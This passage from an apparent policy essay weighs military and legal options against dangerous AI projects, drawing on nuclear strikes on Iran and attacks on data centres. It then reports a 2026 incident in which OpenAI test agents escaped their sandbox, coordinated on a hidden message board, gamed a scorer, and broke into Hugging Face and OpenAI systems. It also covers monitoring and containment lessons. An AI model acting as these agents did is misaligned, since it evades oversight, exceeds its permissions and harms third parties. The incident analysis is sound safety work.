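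Estimates of the delay are correspondingly small. Ramberg estimates that cyberattacks on Iran's centrifuges set the programme back by months. American officials said in 2010 that technical problems at Natanz had left Iran three to five years from a weapon, but the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center found this hard to reconcile with the plant's growing output.

Iran responded by shutting down many centrifuges, which probably limited further damage, and then continued its programme. The sabotage didn't start a war, perhaps partly because the Iranians probably didn't know at first why their machines were failing. For the same reason, it could not have worked as a warning. A state that sabotages an AI project to make a rival stop, and not just to slow it down, has to let the rival find out that the project was sabotaged.

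### The strikes of June 2025

By 2025 Iran had three working enrichment plants and about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Enriching it to 90% would take little further work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that the stock would be enough for about ten bombs.

The attackers had excellent intelligence and still disagreed about what it meant. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* recounts that the United States and Israel both knew of suspicious experiments and computer modelling. American analysts thought Iran was not building a weapon and would need at least three months to make one it could deliver. Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, thought Iran could put together a crude device in 15 days. The estimates differ partly because a crude device is much easier to make than a missile warhead.

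Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined later. Together they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants. The US dropped 12 bunker-buster bombs on Fordow, a plant under a mountain, but used only cruise missiles at Isfahan, reportedly because the tunnels there were too deep for the bombs to reach. Much of the enriched uranium was probably in those tunnels.

In a leaked early assessment, made with low confidence, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by months. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years", and the director of the CIA reportedly agreed, according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*. Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports a later American estimate that before the strikes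 Iran could probably have built a bomb in three to six months, and that afterwards it would have needed nine months to a year. By that estimate, the strikes added three to nine months.

Most of the disagreement is about whether Iran can still reach its uranium. In one CSIS scenario, it can, and could enrich enough for a bomb in roughly one to three months. If the stock is buried or destroyed, enriching that much would take at least six to twelve months.

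All these figures measure time from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so they show how much warning other countries would have. Bombing can lengthen that warning while making Iran more likely to decide to build a bomb.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Vice President JD Vance said the goal was to stop Iran from ever having a nuclear weapon. Most of the American targets were not nuclear, though Israel hit some nuclear sites. Two months later, US intelligence still thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb.

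Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places that American bombs could not reach. The former inspector David Albright thought that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had destroyed know-how and made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

The harm was far greater than in 1981. The attacks killed many civilians. Iran struck Amazon data centres and cut off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which The News International says blocked about 20% of the world's oil supplies and caused a global energy crisis. The two sides agreed a truce in April and signed a memorandum in June on ending the war.

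Iran's programme is now much harder to monitor. IAEA inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began in June 2025. Iran had declared the plant only the day before. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has kept inspectors out of every site bombed in June 2025. It says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities again, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

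It is less clear whether Iran has also become more determined. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, satellite pictures showed no sign by the summer of 2026 that Iran was enriching uranium again or digging out its stock, but they did show that it had kept building a deeply buried centrifuge site near Natanz after the 2025 strikes. The pictures could fit either an Iran that had given up on a bomb or one that was waiting for a safer moment.

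### When an attack buys time

Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every known strike on nuclear facilities since 1941 and found that some hindered the target's programme. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were easier to set back because each had concentrated its programme in one place. Targets that depended on foreign suppliers were also easier to set back, because an attack could scare the suppliers off. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that Iran had dispersed its sites, probably had secret ones, and could rebuild without much outside help, which has largely proved right.

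Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, offers a hypothesis about which programmes are worth attacking. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One with a partly developed programme may give up or try harder. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. The hypothesis fits Syria and Iraq, and Iran would test the part about countries that have mastered the technology. But the brief counts only three attacks before 2011 that were aimed narrowly at a nuclear programme, so there is very little evidence for the pattern.

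The brief also warns that a successful strike can make other countries feel safer than they are. After the strike on Osirak, other countries focused on the ruined reactor and failed to notice a nuclear programme many times its size.

### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can also authorise force.

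Lawyers disagree about whether a state may defend itself before it is attacked. Supporters of such a right usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces from Canada burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote afterwards that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate. This standard allows some pre-emptive force but rules out preventive force.

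In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council strongly condemned Israel's raid on Osirak as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. All 15 members voted for the resolution, including the United States. The council told Israel not to repeat such attacks and said that Iraq deserved redress, but it imposed no penalty.

Opinion of the raid improved after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear* notes that people now often cite it as a precedent for striking enemies who pose no immediate threat. Many of them admire the raid because they think it worked, but that would not show it was lawful.

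The strikes of June 2025 are also hard to justify under Webster's test. American intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a weapon, and inspectors had planned a visit for the day the bombing began, so other means were still available. Defenders of the strikes can reply that Israel and Iran had exchanged fire in 2024 and were already in an armed conflict, so Israel didn't need to show that a new attack was imminent.

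### Could a dangerous AI project count as imminent?

Training a model is not an armed attack, and a reckless developer doesn't intend one. A government that wanted to bomb the project in self-defence would have to show that the system was about to do something as harmful as an armed attack, and that the country hosting it would not or could not stop it. The argument might succeed if that country's leaders had announced that they would use the system to disable a rival's armed forces, but it is much weaker when the fear is that the developer will lose control of the system.

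Timing makes this worse. The best evidence that a system is dangerous would be its own behaviour, such as an attempt to copy its weights to outside computers. But attacking the data centre would only help before the copies got out. By the time the threat was imminent enough to meet Webster's test, there might be only hours left to act, or it might already be too late.

Some lawyers would therefore let a state act at its last real opportunity, even if the expected attack is some way off. Begin reasoned similarly in 1981 that the reactor would soon be too dangerous to bomb. Israel struck it when Iraq was still years from a weapon, on evidence that Israel's own intelligence chief doubted. AI development has many moments that could look like the last opportunity: before the chips arrive, before training ends, or before the developer publishes the weights. A frightened government could use any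 of them to justify an attack.

Even without an imminent threat, an attack could be lawful if the Security Council authorised it or the target state had consented in advance. The US and China can each veto an attack on their own developers. Members of MIRI's draft treaty would give advance consent. None of these rules limits a government that wants to shut down a company on its own territory.

### How AI differs from uranium

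An attack on a nuclear programme can still do some good quite late if it buries the material, but a late attack on an AI project may miss a copy of the model's weights stored elsewhere. Iran keeps its uranium enriched to 60% in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. People could move these without heavy equipment, but they would have to carry them out of a tunnel monitored by satellite. The weights of Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard drive at one byte per parameter and, unlike the uranium, can be copied any number of times.

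Most countries would find AI chips harder to replace than centrifuges, which is a point in favour of attacking AI projects. Iran makes its own centrifuges, and CSIS assumes that even after the strikes Iran could make 75 to 100 a month. Most countries would have to buy replacements for bombed AI chips from the few firms that make them, and those firms' governments could block the sale, as France refused to rebuild Osirak. But China can get chips from Huawei, and American developers can expect their own government to help them get new ones. An attack would therefore cause the longest delay in the countries least likely to have a frontier developer.

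A six-month delay would also matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme that has gone on for decades, because it is about as long as the American lead over China. An attack as effective as the one in June 2025 could therefore change who was ahead, whereas destroying Osirak did not help another country to build a bomb. The target would have good reason to suspect that the real purpose was to put a rival ahead, and that rival might be no more careful.

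Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor before it began operating, so few people outside Iraq's nuclear programme lost anything they used. A large data centre may be running a hospital's records or a bank's payments while it trains a model, so an attacker would find it harder to keep the damage proportionate.

Nuclear inspectors can also weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. They know that about 25 kilograms at 90% is enough for one bomb, and their guidelines call for checking material like Iran's every month. Even with these measurements, the American and Israeli estimates ranged from 15 days to several months. AI has no agreed quantity to measure, and better training methods leave hardly any physical trace. After the bombing of Iran, the IAEA could still tell its members that it had lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium, but nobody could draw up a similar account of an AI project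 after an attack.

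## Military strikes on data centres

In March 2026, Iran carried out the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, in retaliation for the American and Israeli bombing campaign. Drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power to businesses, universities and governments. Another drone landed near a third AWS data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. The attack gives some idea of what bombing an AI project would achieve, although Iran was not trying to stop one.

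### The attack on Amazon

*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that water used to fight the fires did further damage in some places. All three sites went offline. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. By the evening of 3 March, AWS said recovery in the UAE was progressing, but it still advised customers to move their work out of the Middle East and direct internet traffic away from the UAE and Bahrain.

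Amazon's design limited the disruption. AWS has 39 regions, each with at least three separate groups of data centres, and when one data centre fails, others nearby normally take over. Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, said that losing one data centre would hardly matter, but that losing several in the same group might leave too little capacity. The groups in a region are far enough apart to survive a fire or a flood, but they are all within 100 kilometres of each other, so an enemy can send drones to several of them in one night. Even so, the effects of the strikes stayed local, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages worldwide.

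Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including its use of Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. Under the laws of war, military use can make a commercial building a lawful target. An attacker would not have that justification against a company training a dangerous model for commercial sale.

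Attacks of this kind are becoming more common. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards later named dozens of American companies' sites as targets, including some of Microsoft's and Google's. In October, Ukrainian drones took out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, after Russia struck data centres in Ukraine, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. But all these countries were already at war, so their attacks are little evidence of how a nuclear power would respond if a rival bombed one of its data centres in peacetime.

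### What a strike would do to an AI project

A data centre is easy to find and disable. Its fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop intruders rather than military strikes, and much of its cooling and power equipment stands outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that knocking out some of the chillers could take a site fully offline. Damaging only the chillers would leave the chips intact, so the delay would last until the chillers were replaced. Manufacturers usually build large chillers and generators to order, so replacing many of them could take months.

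If a data centre fails, moving a frontier training run to another site is much harder than restarting a bank's software in another city. The run needs tens of thousands of chips joined by fast links, and few other sites have that many to spare. The developer would probably still have a recent snapshot of the half-trained model stored elsewhere.

Suppose a developer has two months of training left on 100,000 chips when a strike disables the site. If its only other site has 50,000 of the same chips, the remaining training will take at least four months instead of two, plus the time needed to clear that site of other work. A developer with a second site as large as the first might be delayed by only a week or two, while one with no second site would have to wait for repairs.

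Bombing works best against a developer that has nearly all its chips in one place. It would work less well against Chinese developers that rent American chips in South-East Asia, because strikes on China would leave those chips running. The American government could deal with these developers better by using its export rules to cut off much of their access to those chips.

A finished model is a poor target for a strike because it needs so few chips to run that its operator can easily move it elsewhere.

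The Amazon attack also shows that the United States and China, the main focus of MAIM, are not the only countries that could stop a developer by force. Iran has no frontier AI developer, but it put three American-owned sites out of action. American companies plan to build much larger sites nearby, including the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which Kahn notes would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, suggested that data centres in the region might need missile defence. A frightened or hostile government with long-range drones could interrupt a training run there, even if it knew almost nothing about the model or the company's safeguards.

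### The proposal to plan for strikes on China

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that raised the possibility of American strikes on Chinese data centres. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match humans at a wide variety of tasks. He asks what the United States and China should do if AGI is imminent or already exists, but does not predict when or whether it will arrive.

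Strikes are discussed as an option if China has AGI, or is close to it, and the United States does not. *鲁莽至极* ("Utterly Reckless", 2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, reports that Stokes thinks a surprise technological breakthrough could put China ahead. The options he lists include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks, and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could be preventive, coming before China had finished building AGI.

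His formal recommendation is milder. He wants the US government to rehearse such a crisis to work out at what point, and how, it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. At an online event the following week, he said the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He also recommends preparing to copy or steal Chinese AGI if China develops it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with Beijing.

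Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He is more worried about bombing, which he calls the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war (*Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*).

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. He thought that attacking them over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless. 华侨网 objects that Stokes uses a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It accepts that a think tank does not make American policy, but says that discussing such attacks openly poisons the atmosphere. That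 could harm existing diplomacy, since Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

Strikes would also probably work badly in the case Stokes is worried about. If China overtook the United States despite having far less compute, the most likely reason would be a much better training method. China would then need less hardware than anyone expected, and because its researchers would still know the method, it might be able to repeat the training on whatever chips survived. Bombing would do more harm to a country that was catching up by building enormous data centres, but its rivals would see that coming years ahead and have time to try other responses.

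Stokes himself writes that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, and might fail. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single moment that outsiders can observe. A president might therefore be unsure whether China had reached the point that justified an attack, and how much reaching it mattered.

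Stokes's conditions also don't depend on how careful the developer is. He lists large-scale misalignment and loss of control among the ways AGI could affect the balance of power, but he discusses strikes because China might be first, so a careful Chinese laboratory could be a target while a reckless American one would not be. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued instead that countries should limit large training runs everywhere and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the limit. That rule would cover American companies too, but it would also apply to a careful developer that trained too large a model.

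### Why rivals might fight instead of bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon asked in a 1995 paper why they sometimes fight anyway. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's two main answers to superintelligence.

Private information is one reason rival governments may fight instead of making a deal. Each government knows more than its rival about its own strength, and has reason to exaggerate it. The Soviet Union is said to have flown the same aircraft over a military parade more than once to make its air force look larger. If both sides overestimate their chances of winning, they may find no deal that both will accept. AI makes this worse because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what the models inside can do.

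Delaney worries more about the other answer, the commitment problem. A deal fails if one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot convince the other that it won't. Delaney thinks a country that alone had superintelligence would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the rest of the world could no longer restrain it. Whether it kept its earlier promises would then depend on its goodwill.

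Delaney imagines two countries, Strongland and Weakville, and gives Strongland an 80% chance of winning a war between them. They dispute something worth 100 points, and each side would lose 10 points by going to war. Strongland expects 80 − 10 = 70 points from fighting, and Weakville expects 20 − 10 = 10. If Weakville hands over 80 points and keeps 20, both do better than they would by fighting.

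Now suppose that Weakville will have superintelligence in a year, and that this will cut Strongland's share to 5%. Suppose also that the 100 points arrive evenly over twenty years. Even if Weakville gives up everything in the first year, Strongland gets only 5 points, followed by 5% of the remaining 95. Peace is then worth

5 + 0.05 × 95 = 9.75 points,

compared with 70 for attacking now. Weakville would happily promise to keep paying the full 80%, since a war would leave it with only 10 points. But nothing would force it to keep paying after the first year, so Strongland attacks.

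Peace becomes more attractive if superintelligence might not bring a decisive advantage. If d is the chance that it does, and Strongland otherwise keeps its 80% share, peace is worth 5 + 0.95 × (80 − 75d) points. This is less than the 70 points for war when d is above about 15%. Delaney puts d above 50%, which favours war. A commenter under the essay, who had spent some time on the question, puts it below 10%, which favours peace. The commenter argues that hardly any weapon superintelligence might produce would reliably stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

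Strongland would lose far more than 10 points in a war between nuclear powers, though. If it lost 50, attacking would be worth only 30, and d would have to be above about 72% to make attacking worthwhile. If it lost more than about 70, Strongland would do better to wait even if it was certain to lose its place in the world. The example also assumes that a war would stop Weakville for good. A strike that delayed Weakville by six months would leave Strongland facing the same choice again, with a better-protected target.

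Delaney suggests two ways to make promises more believable. Advanced lie detectors might show whether leaders meant to keep an agreement, and a country might build a superintelligence that refused to help it overpower others. Neither would help much with a reckless developer. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believed its system was safe would pass a lie detector test. A built-in refusal would reassure other countries only if the developer knew how to make the system keep to it, and a reckless developer may not. Other countries would learn more by inspecting the developer's safeguards than by testing whether it was sincere.

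### What leaders would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies it to AGI. According to *Import AI 430*, an issue of Jack Clark's AI newsletter, the paper finds that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

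The size, speed and permanence of the shift in power also matter in the Strongland example. A smaller shift would leave Strongland with more after the first year. A slower one would give it more years of payments, and a temporary one would let it recover its share later. Leaders' decisions depend on what they believe about these factors, whether or not they are right.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that powerful AI will change the world, they may also give those leaders a reason to attack. Clark does not think the case for informing leaders is conclusive, though keeping them uninformed sounds crazy.

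RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise suggests that which danger leaders hear about also matters. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise, in which participants played senior officials advising the US president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered to be AGI, and asked for direct government support.

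Participants had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They often recommended investing more and relaxing energy rules so that American developers could move faster. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China.

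Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI development or hold back China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Leaders might therefore become less aggressive when warned about loss of control and more aggressive when warned about Chinese dominance. But six runs of an exercise are thin evidence, and the participants may have brought their existing views with them. They also knew that their advice would not lead to real missile strikes.

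### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller propose "AGI Rideout", a strategy that does not depend on attacking anyone. The name recalls the Cold War idea of riding out a nuclear attack. A country whose forces could survive a first strike had less reason to launch at the first warning, and its enemy had less reason to strike.

To apply this to AI, they would have the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and accidents, and develop defences against the new military capabilities that AI might give its rivals. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however AGI arrives and to keep as many choices open as possible for later leaders, not to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

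Good defences would reduce the chance that a rival's superintelligence gave it a decisive advantage. In the Strongland example, cutting that chance from 50% to 10% would be enough to make peace the better choice, even if war did little damage. Resilience would also reduce what an attacker could gain by striking American data centres. The Amazon strikes give this some support, since backup sites kept the disruption local.

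Rideout would be much less useful if one country pulled ahead suddenly. Defenders need time to discover what a new weapon can do and to build something that stops it. If AI research sped up so much that a rival gained years of progress in a few months, American defences might be out of date before anyone installed them. The strategy therefore makes more sense if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, than if it happens as Delaney fears.

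Stronger defences are only a partial answer to a misaligned system. Better-protected hospitals, power grids and weapons would be harder for either a foreign army or an uncontrolled AI to attack. They would therefore help even before a government knew which it was facing, which it may not know at first. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on another exercise, "Robot Insurgency", describes participants advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible emerged as a key need, because it would affect how other countries responded.

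Deterrence would help much less against a misaligned AI system. The United States can threaten China with the loss of things its leaders value, but it might have no idea what the system values or whether the system would take a threat seriously. Threatening the country where the system was running could mean punishing a government that was also trying to shut it down.

Resilient data centres might even help a dangerous model survive. When a site fails, the backup arrangements that restart a bank's payments in another building would also restart a model running in the same cloud. Cloud companies could reduce this problem by giving their staff a way to suspend all of one customer's programs at once, including backups, without interrupting other customers. They would have to keep those controls out of reach of any AI system that helps to manage the cloud.

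Rideout would not directly restrain a reckless American developer, because the strategy does not try to change the pace of development. It might do so indirectly, because American leaders who believed that the country could survive coming second would find it easier to tell a company to stop and fix its safeguards. Someone in government would still need to know that the safeguards were bad and have the power to give the order.

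## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using other tools. These agents were already doing damage, so OpenAI had to contain them rather than prevent the incident. It has published enough dates to show how long each step took.

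Almost everything known about the response comes from OpenAI, mainly from a technical report it published in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. These outside investigators studied how the agents behaved, but not how OpenAI detected or handled the incident. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

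### Early signs

OpenAI meant the agents in many of its training runs to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in an internal service that supplied the agents with software, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had also bypassed their restrictions and reached the internet.

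An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time. A month later, on 27 June, a security tool flagged odd activity on the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, and late on 4 July their traffic crashed it.

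### Why the first repair failed

While restoring the service on 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route the agents had used. Early on 6 July they brought a rebuilt version online, which happened to erase the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents regained internet access, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

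The responders had treated the problem as a break-in to one piece of software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Two groups of OpenAI staff had already seen it, one in late May and the other on 27 June. If the leaders had known, they would have seen that agents had repeatedly got round their restrictions for nearly six weeks, and might have doubted that closing one route would stop them.

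The repair also left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the internet, and later found that the training had sometimes rewarded them for going out of bounds. A new server could not undo the effects of that training, so to stop the behaviour OpenAI also had to withdraw the model, which it did about two weeks later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

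The restarted tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them joined the new message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attack came from agents running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though some agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale.

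Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the codes without doing the tasks. They then spent most of their effort making their answers look legitimate to the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. None of this could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the code.

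Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was clearly unethical, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data, but hundreds more continued the attack.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied private code and collected credentials. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Activity then fell sharply. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face was also trying to stop the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help end the attack two days after detecting it.

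Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. In separate attacks, agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about the incident on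 21 July.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | Alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests, 19 July | 68 days |
| OpenAI staff notice messages and internet access, about 26 May | The same alert | About 54 days |
| First security alert, 27 June | The same alert | 22 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | The same alert | 8 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI makes the link and tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
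| Alert, 12:03 on 19 July | Staff begin stopping the tests, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert, 19 July | Last known copy from the model family shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

Most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop the agents. But in the last few hours, between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdowns, agents took over a machine in OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

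### Shutting the models down

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI cut most of the research systems' network access and blocked ExploitGym from running. It also began rebuilding the systems the agents had compromised.

By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model and its close relatives had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. Two days later, it halted all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down. This is a mild precedent for Gruetzemacher's warning about a dormant copy on a forgotten machine, though in this case OpenAI was searching its own machines.

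OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage and removed researchers' copies. It also paused some training of its newest models intended for release while it tested its security and moved staff to safety work. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The attempt to contain one system had therefore delayed the next. Meanwhile, employees across the industry were asking, in the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, for the means to slow down together.

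### What monitoring might have caught

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often described what they were doing in plain words. But OpenAI used what it knew about the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, the estimate may be too optimistic.

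An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert and correctly worked out much of what was happening, but let the test continue. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

If the June alert had counted as severe, this rule would have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. If staff had received the 19 July alert immediately and followed the rule, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule will interrupt some harmless work, but staff no longer have to prove that something is dangerous before they stop it. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger shutdowns automatically.

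OpenAI also ran the test without many of the safeguards it provides to customers, to measure everything the model could do. In later experiments, it found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. Developers need to test capable models with fewer safeguards to judge how dangerous they are, so they will keep running such tests and will need stronger containment when they do.

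Forlini notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to keep trying whatever the consequences.

### Slower reports in Australia and Philadelphia

Two other incidents that summer did less harm, but the people affected took much longer to find out. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

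OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, during a search through billions of past training and test runs. It told the agency that runs the portal 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it was sent. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, three months after it happened.

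The agent had reached non-public files, including parts of the portal's internal program files and settings. The medical data it reached were aggregate statistics, not patients' records. Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and the delay in reporting it utterly unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

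The Philadelphia case involved Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, which on 18 July was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, where a spam filter had flagged it, so nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

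Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days after the break-in, while the Australian agency heard after 83 days and the Philadelphia police after 81. The main difference is that Hugging Face had caught the intruders itself. When a victim notices nothing, the developer has to find the incident by searching its own records, often with no particular reason to look. A system that tried to avoid attention would probably also be found slowly, if at all.

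OpenAI had already found the breach in the Australian case, so its extra 29-day delay had a different cause. A legal deadline for telling victims could shorten such delays. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, a model OpenAI used only internally.

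METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent investigators could also check a company's account of its own response. METR and Redwood did not do this at OpenAI.

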